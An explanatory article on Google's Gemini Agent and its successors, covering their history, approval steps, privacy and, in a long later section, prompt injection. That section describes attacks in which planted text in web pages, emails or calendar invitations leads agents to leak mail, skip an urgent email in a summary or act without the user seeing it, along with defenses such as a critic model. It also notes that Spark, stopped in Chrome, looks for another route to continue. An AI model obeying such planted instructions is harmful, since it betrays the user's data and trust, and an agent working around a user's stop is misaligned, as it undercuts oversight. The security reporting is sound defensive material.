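# Gemini Agent: Google's multi-step task agent in the Gemini app

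## What is Gemini Agent, and where did it come from?

Gemini Agent is an experimental feature of the Gemini app, Google's consumer AI assistant. It plans multi-step tasks, such as sorting an inbox or booking a rental car, and carries them out in the user's Google apps and on the web. Google previewed it in May 2025 as Agent Mode, drawing on an older browsing experiment called Project Mariner. It released Gemini Agent on 18 November 2025 to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. Gemini Spark, a more ambitious agent that Google announced in May 2026, has since taken its place. Google now calls Spark "Tasks in Gemini" and has offered it free in six countries since 17 November 2026.

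An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions through tools, rather than only answering in text. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2025), gave much the same definition in *Google I/O 2025* when he announced Agent Mode, describing an agent as an advanced model with access to tools that acts on the user's behalf and under the user's control. If a user asks for a rental car under $80 a day, an ordinary chatbot gives suggestions, while an agent can look up the flight times in the user's email, compare rentals and fill in the booking.

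Gemini Agent works mainly through connected apps and a remote browser. A connected app is a service, such as Gmail or Google Calendar, that the user has allowed Gemini to read and act in. The remote browser is a web browser on Google's servers that the agent operates by clicking and typing, and that the user can open and take over at any time. Google's help page for the feature, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, mostly calls it the "live web browser". Because Gmail is also a website, the agent may be able to act in it through the remote browser even after the user has disconnected the Gmail app.

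The uses Google lists there are household and office tasks: categorizing email and drafting replies, summarizing the day ahead, rearranging a calendar around the user's goals, researching on websites (including ones that need a sign-in), and booking restaurants and places to stay. One sample request is for an iced latte from the nearest drive-thru, with the order filled in so the user only has to confirm it.

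Google Cloud's enterprise "Gemini agent", which the company announced in October 2026, is a separate product for businesses, despite the name.

### Project Mariner and Agent Mode

Google released Project Mariner, a research prototype of a web browser agent, in December 2024. Mariner took frequent screenshots of the browser, recognized the buttons and text in them, and then clicked or typed, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). (The same article puts Mariner's debut at Google's conference in May 2025, about five months too late.) Such an agent can in principle use any site that a person can use, without the site's owner having to provide a special connection. But processing a stream of images takes a lot of computing power, which can make these agents slow, and they sometimes pick the wrong option.

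*Project Mariner*, a product page from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes an agent that works in three stages. The agent first identifies what is on the screen, including text, code, images and forms. It then turns the user's goal into steps and shows an outline of its reasoning. Finally, it navigates sites to carry out the steps, while the user can add instructions, stop it or take over. In one example, Mariner finds a recent furniture order in an email inbox, then goes to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to find someone to assemble the item. Gemini Agent later followed the same pattern of using private information from one place to act in another.

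Google announced Agent Mode at I/O, its annual developer conference, on 20 May 2025. Pichai presented it as a way to bring agents into the Gemini app, which then had more than 400 million monthly users. His example was an apartment search, which was for two people in Austin, Texas, according to the report from The Verge that appears in techyes' *Google agent mode gemini app project mariner i o 2025*. The agent would find listings on sites such as Zillow, adjust the search filters, and schedule a tour. It would access the listings partly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic that lets an agent use an outside service directly instead of working through its web pages.

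Google described its plans for Agent Mode most fully in a companion post, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. Agent Mode would combine live web browsing, in-depth research and links to the user's Google apps. The user would state an objective, and Gemini would manage the task from start to finish "with minimal oversight from you". Ultra subscribers would get early access on desktop "soon".

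In the same keynote, Pichai attributed two other features to Mariner, not to Agent Mode. The first was multitasking. According to Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, the updated Mariner used several agents together and could work on up to ten tasks at once. This was possible because its browsers now ran on virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The second was "teach and repeat", in which the user demonstrates a task once and the agent learns a plan for similar tasks later. Google said it would bring more of Mariner's capabilities to its other products during the year, but did not say that these two would be among them.

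### What Google released in November 2025

Google released the feature six months later, on the same day as Gemini 3, the model that powered it, and renamed it Gemini Agent. The launch post, Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, credits "insights from Project Mariner" and gives two main examples. If a user asks the agent to organize their inbox, it prioritizes the to-dos and drafts replies for approval. If they ask for help booking a mid-size SUV for next week's trip at under $80 a day, it finds the flight details in their email, compares rentals within the budget and prepares the booking.

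At launch, the agent could browse the web, do research, and work across Google's own apps, which were the main parts of the plans from May. The launch examples did not include the apartment search, and neither the launch post nor that day's entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) mentions Zillow or MCP. An Ultra subscriber could presumably have sent the agent to Zillow's website through the remote browser. A direct connection came more than a year after the demonstration, when Google began adding Zillow as a connected app for Spark, Gemini Agent's successor, on 7 July 2026.

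Mariner's two extra features did not fully carry over to Gemini Agent. It could run at most three tasks at once. Google's help page lists nothing like "teach and repeat". The closest feature is the scheduled action, a task that Gemini runs automatically at set times. Users set one up by describing the task rather than demonstrating it.

The largest change was in how much attention Google expected from the user. The May announcement had referred to "minimal oversight", but by March 2026 Google was telling users that their active supervision was the most important protection against the feature's risks. The agent was also designed to stop for approval before steps such as sending a message or making a purchase. This was a more cautious product than the one announced in May, and probably a more realistic one for software that can read a person's email and spend their money.

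Few people could use it. A user had to meet all of these conditions:

- be in the United States and aged 18 or over;
- use Gemini in English;
- sign in with a personal Google account, since work, school and supervised accounts did not qualify;
- hold a Google AI Ultra subscription on that same account;
- leave on Keep Activity, the setting under which Google saves a user's Gemini history.

Gemini Agent was available first on the web. In March 2026, Google was still releasing it gradually in the mobile app. At that time it also did not work in the versions of Gemini inside Google Messages, Chrome or Android XR, Google's system for headsets. Chrome had a separate agent called auto browse, which Google began offering to US subscribers of Ultra and the cheaper Pro plan in January 2026.

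The subscription was the most demanding of these conditions. Ultra cost $249.99 a month when Google introduced it in May 2025, with half off for a new subscriber's first three months. The plan also included higher limits on Google's other AI products. On 19 May 2026 Google added a $100 version, though Project Genie, another Google experiment, still required a $200 option, according to Engadget's *The Google AI Ultra plan now starts at $100 a month* (2026). Google announced Spark the same day, so Gemini Agent required the $250 plan for the whole time it was the app's newest agent.

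Under the usage limits Google published, an Ultra subscriber in May 2026 could make up to 200 agent requests a day and run three agent tasks at once. The free, Plus and Pro plans did not include any agent requests. Google reserved the right to change the limits without notice.

### From Gemini Agent to Tasks

Google shut down Project Mariner on 4 May 2026. It gave no warning, according to the PCMag story in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Wired had reported in March, however, that Google was moving staff off the project. In a notice on Mariner's old landing page, Google wrote that the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for "complex tasks". Mariner's users in the US already had the Ultra subscription that Gemini Agent required, so they could switch at no extra cost, but their limit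 on simultaneous tasks fell from ten to three.

The suggestion was out of date fifteen days later, on 19 May, when Google announced Gemini Spark in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the laptop or locks the phone. Users can give it recurring tasks, set conditions that trigger a task, and teach it "skills", which are reusable instructions for jobs they do often. It initially ran on the newer Gemini 3.5 model.

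Spark otherwise had much in common with Gemini Agent. It worked in Gmail, Docs and other Google apps, and Google designed it to ask before spending money or sending email. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* reported that Spark went first to Ultra subscribers in the US, about a week after the announcement, and that it also had a remote browser. Gemini Agent and Spark therefore did overlapping work in the same app for the same paying customers.

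Spark spread much faster than Gemini Agent had. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records its first release outside the US on 17 June, though many countries were excluded. By 14 July Ultra subscribers could get it wherever Google offered the Gemini app, except in the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Two days later Google began opening it to US subscribers on the $20-a-month Pro plan.

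In October, Google began to drop the Spark name. *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported on 12 October that Google had put "Chat" and "Task" buttons just above the text box, and that "Task" was Spark, which users had previously reached through a side menu. Two days later, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reported that the new button was in the iPhone and Android apps but not yet on the web, and that the Spark branding had gone from the interface.

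Google made Gemini Agent free in six countries on 17 November 2026, one day short of a year after its launch. Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced the release in *Put Gemini to work for you*. The free version runs on a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen and is available in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. Until then, only Pro and Ultra subscribers had the feature, which Google had sold for $250 a month a year earlier. Google also added more advanced functions, starting in the US, including phone calls to businesses and instructions by text message. Rijo puts the Gemini app's audience at more than a billion people a month.

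### Did Google withdraw Gemini Agent?

Google does not appear to have announced an end to Gemini Agent. Its release notes list the launch of Gemini Agent in November 2025 and of Spark in May 2026, but no entry through the end of July 2026 says that Gemini Agent was discontinued. The post that introduced Spark does not mention Gemini Agent either, so the evidence that Spark replaced it is indirect.

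Shortly before the May 2026 conference, 9to5Google took apart a test version of the Google app for Android and found the name "Gemini Spark" on a feature previously called "Gemini Agent" (*‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app*, 2026). This suggests that Google's developers thought of Spark as the next version of the agent, not as a second one. It is weaker evidence that the old feature was about to be removed, because "Gemini Agent" may have been a working title for the new software, and 9to5Google warns that its readings of unreleased code can be imperfect.

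Google's own website is better evidence that the company no longer seeks customers for Gemini Agent. The product page that used to advertise it now carries *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, where Google offers Tasks for the same kind of work, such as planning a trip, sorting email and preparing a morning briefing.

Google stopped presenting Gemini Agent as a separate product sometime between May 2026 and the free release of Tasks in November. In May, it was still sending Mariner's users to Gemini Agent and listing the agent's limits for Ultra subscribers.

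## How does it carry out a task, and when must it ask?

Users start a Gemini Agent task in the ordinary Gemini chat by opening the Tools menu in the text box, choosing Agent and typing what they want done. Gemini then makes a plan, shows it to the user and carries it out using the apps and websites it needs, stopping at certain points to ask for approval.

The request to rent a mid-size SUV for next week's trip at under $80 a day shows how Gemini Agent carries out a task. Google's launch post describes the agent's part in one sentence, and its help page gives the general sequence for any task. Neither follows the rental from start to finish, so some of the steps below are inferences.

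### The rental car, step by step

The request depends on the user's email, so Gemini needs access to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. If the user has not connected Workspace, Gemini asks them to.

Gemini may then ask for more details before it makes a plan. Google gives no sample questions, but the rental request is unclear in places. The $80 might or might not include taxes and insurance, and the user's inbox might contain two trips for next week. Google's documents don't guarantee that the agent will ask about either. A wrong guess would affect the rest of the task. For example, if the agent picked the wrong flight, it would compare prices for the wrong dates.

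The agent then makes a plan. Google says it uses Gemini 3 to break a complex task into smaller steps. The user sees the planned actions and the information Gemini would share with the remote browser. For the rental, the plan would presumably include searching Gmail for the flight, comparing cars on rental sites and filling in a reservation form. The shared information would include the dates and the airport, and later the driver's name and contact details. To change the plan, the user types another prompt, for instance to exclude a company or to collect the car downtown. They then review each task and choose "Decline" or "Confirm", or respond to the whole list with "Decline all" or "Confirm all".

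Google says the agent can use the connected apps, the remote browser, Deep Research (which researches a question across many web pages and writes a report) and Canvas (a workspace for making documents and simple apps). It finds the flight through the Gmail connection. Google does not say which tool compares the rentals, but the remote browser seems more likely than Deep Research, because rental prices depend on dates and places that a customer enters on the site. Canvas has no obvious use in this task.

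If the agent decides it needs the browser, it asks the user to "allow content sharing", according to Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025). It then opens a new pane with a fresh copy of Chrome, where it scrolls and clicks while the user watches. So the agent asks for permission at least once before it reaches a rental site.

The documented part of the example ends with a prepared booking. The agent has presumably chosen a car and filled in the form, and now needs approval to submit it. If the rental company requires a card number, the user would probably have to take control of the browser and type it in. Once the user approves, the agent would submit the form and report the result in the chat, where the user can ask follow-up questions.

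### Email and calendar

For email, the agent mostly reads, sorts and drafts. Android Authority gives a sample request: find the latest unread message from Hadlee, look in Drive for files on the project he mentions, and draft a short reply promising to follow up tomorrow. The agent can do all of this through its direct connections to Gmail and Drive, without opening a browser. Because it only drafts the reply, the user can correct the wording or a wrong file before Hadlee sees it.

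The agent can also create new material from the same private information. It can scan unread messages for things to do and add them to Google Tasks, Google's to-do list app. It can prepare notes for a meeting, or research a topic and turn the findings into slides. In one of Google's examples, it creates a briefing document every weekday at 8 AM. Android Authority describes morning digests that combine meetings and important emails with local news or sports.

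Calendar work can have more immediate effects. Rearranging a calendar around the user's goals could mean creating or moving many events, and a mistake could disrupt other invitees' days too. Scheduling an event is one of the actions the agent should ask about first.

### Websites and sign-ins

The agent uses the remote browser for research and for sites that have no direct connection to Gemini. This browser is separate from the user's own, so it starts without the user's saved passwords or open sessions. If a site needs a sign-in, the user has to take control and enter the details, and the agent can then continue in the account. The remote browser keeps the sign-in for later sessions, so the user may not have to sign in each time.

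Android Authority concluded that this made the agent less versatile than browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, but also less risky, since users could not automate work on their most sensitive accounts. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far, because a user who signs in to a sensitive site through the remote browser gives the agent access to that account. The separate browser mainly ensures that the user decides which accounts to open.

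### Booking and ordering

Besides booking restaurants and places to stay, the agent can buy tickets online, according to Android Authority. As with the rental car, the agent searches, narrows the options and fills in a form, and the user approves the final step.

The iced latte order is a smaller task of the same kind. The agent has to work out where the user is, find a shop that takes online orders and enter the right options. Google does not say how it would do these things, though it would probably use the remote browser for the order. The user also asks the agent to stop once it has filled in the order, so that they only have to confirm. A cautious user could set the same limit for a hotel or a flight rather than depend entirely on the agent's built-in rules.

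### What needs approval

Google designed Gemini Agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as:

- sending an email or other communication;
- modifying the user's data;
- making a purchase;
- submitting a web form;
- scheduling an event.

This list is longer than the one in the launch post, which mentioned only purchases and messages, and Google presents it as examples. The rule on web forms matters most for bookings. A restaurant reservation may be free, and many rental companies take payment at the counter, so a rule about purchases alone would not cover either. Read literally, the rule on web forms would also cover the search form on a rental site. Google presumably means forms that commit the user to something or send their information to someone, since an agent that stopped at every search could hardly compare prices.

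The "Confirm all" button makes it less clear how much the user has approved. Google's help page mentions it after the plan and just before a note on how long the request will take, which suggests that a user can approve several tasks before the agent starts them. If the last task is to book a car, the user might be agreeing to the booking before they know the company, price or cancellation terms. The launch post describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent prepares the booking before the user approves it. Google does not say whether the agent asks again before booking if the user has already chosen "Confirm all".

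When a task requires a password or payment details, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control of the remote browser. Google tells users not to type these details into the chat. The user opens the browser from the chat, selects "Take control", enters the details on the web page, selects "End control" and then tells Gemini to resume.

The user can also take control at any other time, or stop the agent with the "Stop response" button in the chat. Both prevent further steps, but they are useful only if the user is watching, and they cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

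Gemini Agent should refuse some tasks even if the user approves them. Google built in safeguards to recognize tasks that could be harmful or that fall outside the agent's purpose, including some that may violate the company's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The help page does not list these tasks, so a user may learn that a task is not allowed only when Gemini refuses it.

### The 7 AM inbox task

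One of Google's examples is hard to reconcile with the approval rules. It has Gemini go through the user's unread email every morning at 7 AM, summarize what they need to know, create tasks for anything that needs follow-up and archive the unimportant messages. Creating tasks and archiving messages both change the user's data, so the agent should ask before doing either. But the user may well be asleep at 7 AM, and the task would save them little time if they had to approve it every morning.

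Gemini saves a recurring task like this as a scheduled action. Thurrott's *Google Gemini App Adds Scheduled Actions for Paid Users* reported the examples Google gave when it introduced the feature: a summary of the day's calendar and unread email, five blog ideas every Monday, and updates on a favorite sports team. A mistake in one of those gave the user a bad summary, but with Gemini Agent, a scheduled action could also change things in the user's accounts.

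Google warns that if a scheduled action runs while the user is offline, they may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task. It also advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive, which for many people would rule out tasks involving their email.

There are at least three ways the inbox task could work. The user's approval at setup might cover every later run. The agent might write the summary at 7 AM but wait to archive emails until the user responds. Or Google might not count archiving as a change that needs approval, since it is easy to reverse.

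If the agent always waited for confirmation, the warning would make little sense, because a user who was offline would have little to worry about. Google adds that some scheduled tasks in the remote browser may still need confirmation, but the agent can archive email through the Gmail connection without a browser. The archiving therefore seems more likely to go ahead unattended, although Google does not say so.

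Google's rules for Spark, the successor to Gemini Agent, offer some indirect support, though Gemini Agent may have worked differently. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* again lists changing data among the actions that need confirmation, but it also warns that Gemini can make bulk changes to a user's private items in Google Tasks without asking. Edits to shared documents do require approval. Google may have decided that mistakes in private lists matter less than mistakes other people can see.

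A single mistake would usually do little damage, since the archived message still exists, but the mistake could be easy to miss. If the agent wrongly judges a landlord's message to be unimportant, it would probably archive the message and also leave it out of the summary. A user can avoid this risk by asking for the morning summary without archiving.

### What changed with Spark and Tasks

Google gave Spark more access to the user's accounts. From 30 July 2026, US users could permit Spark to work in their own Chrome browser, using their signed-in accounts and saved passwords. Google's examples included scheduling viewings for apartments the user had saved, and researching flights and starting the booking (Thurrott, 2026). For the rental car, Spark could presumably sign in to the user's loyalty account and look for a member's rate, whereas Gemini Agent would have required the user to take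 control for that step.

Spark still had to ask at several points. Chrome requested permission the first time Spark connected to it, and Spark then asked for confirmation before every task that involved web browsing. Spark needed separate permission to use saved passwords. Google Password Manager signs the user in without showing Gemini the password, and the user can withdraw the permission for any site.

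Spark could use "Sign in with Google" in its remote browser if the site offered it and the user confirmed. Otherwise the task stopped until the user signed in by hand.

Stopping a task became more complicated. If the user stopped Spark from browsing in Chrome, it looked for another way to continue, possibly through the remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user had to press a separate Stop button in Spark's text box. A user who saw Spark making a mistake in Chrome and stopped it there might therefore not have stopped the task.

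Users still made payments themselves at this stage. Spark relied on Chrome's agent, auto browse, to work in Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, that agent may ask the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It also aims to ask before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, a step that Gemini Agent's list did not include.

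Google does not promise that these checks always work. It says auto browse may mistakenly complete a purchase without the user's permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. Google holds the user responsible for unexpected results, including purchases.

Tasks in Gemini, the current version, can make payments. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes an example from the November 2026 release in which Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked the user about wattage and color, found a code that saved $10 and checked out through Google Pay. On supported cards, the payment uses a digital token in place of the card number. Users can also set a hard spending cap in advance, which is a firmer limit than the "$80 a day" in the rental request because that figure was only part of a prompt, which the model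 might misread.

Users with a supported card no longer have to type in the number, but they still have to approve the purchase. Google designed Tasks to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* that Gemini also needs approval before it gives out payment or private account information. Rijo noted that it sometimes still leaves the final click to the user.

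During a phone call, the agent cannot easily put a business on hold while it waits for approval. In Google's example, Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service appointment for his minivan. Gemini called both at once and waited on hold. In less than five minutes, it had made an appointment and put it on his calendar. It told the dealership at the start that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. The calls are available only in the US, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

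Neither Newsroom America nor Steele mentions the agent pausing for approval before accepting the appointment it found. Woodward had specified the day, the rough time and which dealerships to call, so his request may have served as the approval. A rental car would be harder to book this way, since the clerk might offer a different model or a higher price, and the agent would have to accept, refuse or call back.

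## How can it be misled, and what happens to private data?

An attacker can mislead Gemini Agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into the user's account, and the instructions are often hidden from the user. The agent may follow them against the user's wishes. The published studies described below tested earlier Gemini assistants and the underlying models, not Gemini Agent itself, and many of the attacks worked.

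Suppose the agent is comparing rental cars and opens a page where someone has written, in white text on a white background, that AI agents should always recommend one particular company. A person wouldn't see that sentence, but the agent's language model receives it with the rest of the page and may mistake it for an instruction. The user then gets a recommendation for that company and has no way of knowing why.

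Gemini Agent can do more harm than giving a bad recommendation because it reads pages and emails written by strangers, has access to the user's private mail and files, and can send information out through websites and messages. To leak private data, an agent needs both access to it and a way to send it out. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* rates the product by name and criticizes it for combining all three abilities in its default setup. As a security vendor, Adversa AI has an interest in finding risks, but Google's own documentation confirms each of these abilities.

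Google gives three examples of what a malicious instruction could tell the agent to do:

- take private information from the user's emails or documents and post it on a public website;
- send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing;
- expose insights about the user based on data in connected apps.

Google adds a fourth risk for Spark, which can also run code on a remote computer: it could run a malicious command or install compromised software that keeps leaking data.

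### Attacks through email and calendar invitations

The study closest to Gemini Agent, Nassi, Cohen and Yair's *Invitation Is All You Need!*, appeared in August 2025, three months before Google released the product. The researchers attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, which then used models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and targeted only their own accounts. The attack usually began when an ordinary question, such as what meetings the user had, led the assistant to read the planted text.

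The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including ones that made the assistants delete calendar events, leak emails, reveal the user's location, stream video of the user over Zoom and open an apartment's windows. An attacker needed a standard computer and the victim's email address. The researchers rated the threats using a method adapted from car security, which combines the damage an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. They rated 73% of the threats high to critical.

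Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google said it had protected all users before the findings became public, and had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that the defenses they proposed would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. They did not base this estimate on attacking Google's products again after the fixes.

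The study applies to Gemini Agent only by analogy, since the agent launched after these fixes and with a newer model. But the agent reads the same kinds of email and calendar entries, so an attacker can reach it through the same channels. Its scheduled actions may make an attack easier, because an agent that goes through unread mail every morning at 7 AM will read a planted message without the user asking anything. Nassi and colleagues expected attacks of this sort on any assistant that processes incoming messages automatically.

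### How often do attacks on the models succeed?

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether instructions planted in outside data can make Gemini mishandle a user's data or permissions. In a post on this work, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that changes to the model itself had significantly improved its ability to recognize and ignore such instructions, with little effect on normal tasks. The company acknowledged that "no model is completely immune" and said it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

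That improvement is in the model. The finished product also has its own filters and approval steps, so the improvement is little help in estimating how often an attack on Gemini Agent would work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of 13 models tested in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts across 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable model.

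One of the scenarios closely resembles Gemini Agent's inbox work. A user asks the assistant for a summary of their urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen. But an attacker who can send a victim any number of emails does not need a high success rate.

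In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro, went as high as 92%. This evidence is more relevant to Gemini Agent, which launched with Gemini 3, but the benchmark again tested models rather than the product.

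In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) later tested OpenClaw, a working agent that is not a Google product. They gave it live test accounts for Gmail and several chat services, and tried 169 attacks with each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Some attacks aimed to make the agent send out a summary of the inbox, which Gemini Agent could also be misled into doing. But some came through group chats and code repositories, which do not appear in Google's examples for Gemini Agent.

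These tests measured a general weakness in the models, so Google had no single flaw to fix. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their own models, which can help in training later ones.

By mid-2026, at least one company, Anthropic, had improved its defenses against prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against the best model from any other company, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to Schneier on Security, prompt injection is still impossible to prevent in general, but developers are getting much better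 at blocking specific cases.

It is hard to tell how far Google has kept up. VentureBeat criticized the Gemini 3 model card, in which Google promised "increased resistance to prompt injections" but reported only improvements over earlier models. Even after a large relative improvement, many attacks could still succeed if the earlier success rate was very high.

### What defenses does the agent have?

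Google says it protects the Gemini app by training the model against attacks, using separate machine-learning models to look for malicious instructions, and adding safeguards to the surrounding system. It described these protections before it released Gemini Agent, but they presumably still apply, since the agent runs in the same app.

The plan that Gemini Agent displays is another safeguard. A user who sees that it includes sharing a passport number to compare rental cars can object before the agent starts. The plan is less useful against prompt injection, because the agent writes it before reading most of the pages and emails that might contain planted instructions. If the agent follows such instructions, the original plan will still look harmless, and the user would have to notice that the agent was no longer following it.

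Google lists another defense for Spark, which limits its browsing to the websites and actions relevant to the task. If a rental site contained an instruction to post the user's emails on an unrelated forum, this limit should stop Spark from visiting the forum. It would help less if the attacker controlled the rental site, since Spark needs that site for the task. Google did not list this limit among Gemini Agent's safeguards in March 2026, so the older agent may not have had it.

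Google says its safeguards for Gemini Agent "do not guarantee protection against all risks", and repeats the warning for Spark and for auto browse, the agent in Chrome.

### Do Chrome's protections cover the remote browser?

Google has published a much more detailed account of agent security for Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) treats a model that reads untrusted web pages as inherently vulnerable. Chrome therefore has other components check the model's planned actions.

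The most important safeguard is the "user alignment critic", a second model that reviews each action before the browser carries it out and blocks any that do not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot mislead it directly. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Chrome prepares to deploy AI 'agents'* presents the critic as Google's answer to a new risk that these agents bring.

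Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. In the full design, the agent may read one group of sites and may click and type only on a second group. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the second group. Another check limits the web addresses the model generates to known, public ones, because an address can carry private information to whoever runs the site. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through these boundaries.

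Parker discusses only Chrome, not Gemini Agent or its remote browser. The remote browser is a copy of Chrome, according to Android Authority's report on the launch, so it could have the same protections, but Google may not have turned them on. Google released Gemini Agent about three weeks before Parker's account, and Google's list of the agent's safeguards includes neither the critic nor the site limits. Gemini Agent probably does have one of the protections Parker describes, because Google trains the Gemini model on known attacks, and that training should benefit any product that uses the model.

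The evidence for Spark is better. When Spark works in the user's own Chrome browser, it uses auto browse, the feature Google wrote these defenses for. Spark's documentation also describes a site restriction that closely resembles Chrome's, and Google does not limit that restriction to the local browser.

### How much does approval help?

User approval works best against harmful actions that the user can see. If a planted instruction leads the agent to email private documents to a stranger, the agent should show the user the message before sending it. A user who reads the address will probably decline. This protection does not depend on the model recognizing the attack, so it can still work when training and filters have failed.

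Confirmation protects the user only if the agent asks for it. Google's examples of actions that need confirmation include sending messages and submitting forms, but not opening a web page or writing a summary. An attack that makes the agent leave an important email out of a summary might therefore never trigger a request for approval. An attack could also avoid one by leaking private information in a web address, which Chrome's check on addresses is meant to prevent.

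Approval also depends on the user paying attention. Someone who has approved 20 harmless steps may not read the next one closely, and the "Confirm all" button encourages approving several at once. Even a careful user may miss a hidden action. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes research on other Gemini assistants in which a user's "yes" to a harmless question also approved a hidden action, a flaw Google has since fixed. Checking afterward is hard too, because an agent's logs are usually too long and complicated for people to inspect, as Dziemian and colleagues point out.

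Nassi and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses, since most users are not security experts. Google, by contrast, calls the user's active supervision the most important protection against risk. Both can be right about Gemini Agent. Supervision matters a great deal if the other defenses are imperfect, but many users will not supervise closely enough.

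Zhao and colleagues tested a way for an agent to ask for approval less often. They filtered what the agent read and checked each action against fixed rules before the agent took it, blocking suspicious actions or sending them to a person. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted only 1% of 899 actions in ordinary work. They designed the defense for that test, so it might do worse against new attacks.

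### What does Google keep?

Private information can also reach other people without an attack. Gemini Agent works only with the Keep Activity setting on, which saves the user's history. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google uses saved activity to improve its services, including by training AI models, and human reviewers look at some of it. Turning the setting off normally keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback, but it also makes Gemini Agent unavailable, so even users paying $250 a month could not opt out this way and keep the agent.

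The reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google says it does not sell personal information or use Gemini chats to show ads, and that it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies. A disconnected chat may still identify the user, however, if it contains an email with their name in it.

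Google advises users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. That advice is easier to follow with a chatbot, where users mostly choose what to type or upload. Gemini Agent finds information itself, so a request to sort the inbox could bring medical results or a salary offer into the chat. Under its notice, Google may use information from connected apps to improve Gemini, though this does not mean that every email the agent reads is used for training or seen by a reviewer.

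By default, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months. The user can change this to 3 or 36 months, turn off automatic deletion, or delete chats by hand. Neither these settings nor manual deletion affects chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google keeps for up to three years. Notebookcheck notes that Google can no longer delete the reviewed copies along with the user's history because it has disconnected them from the account.

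Google collects and stores screen captures, page content and cookies from the remote browser. Cookies let a website recognize a signed-in user. Google may delete them automatically, but until then a later task can start with access to accounts the user signed in to for an earlier one. A planted instruction that misled the agent during the later task could put those accounts at risk.

Google recommends deleting the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. Doing so signs the user out of every site there. Deleting the chat does not remove this data. As of August 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) stated that turning off Keep Activity or deleting Gemini activity does not affect data in the remote browser.

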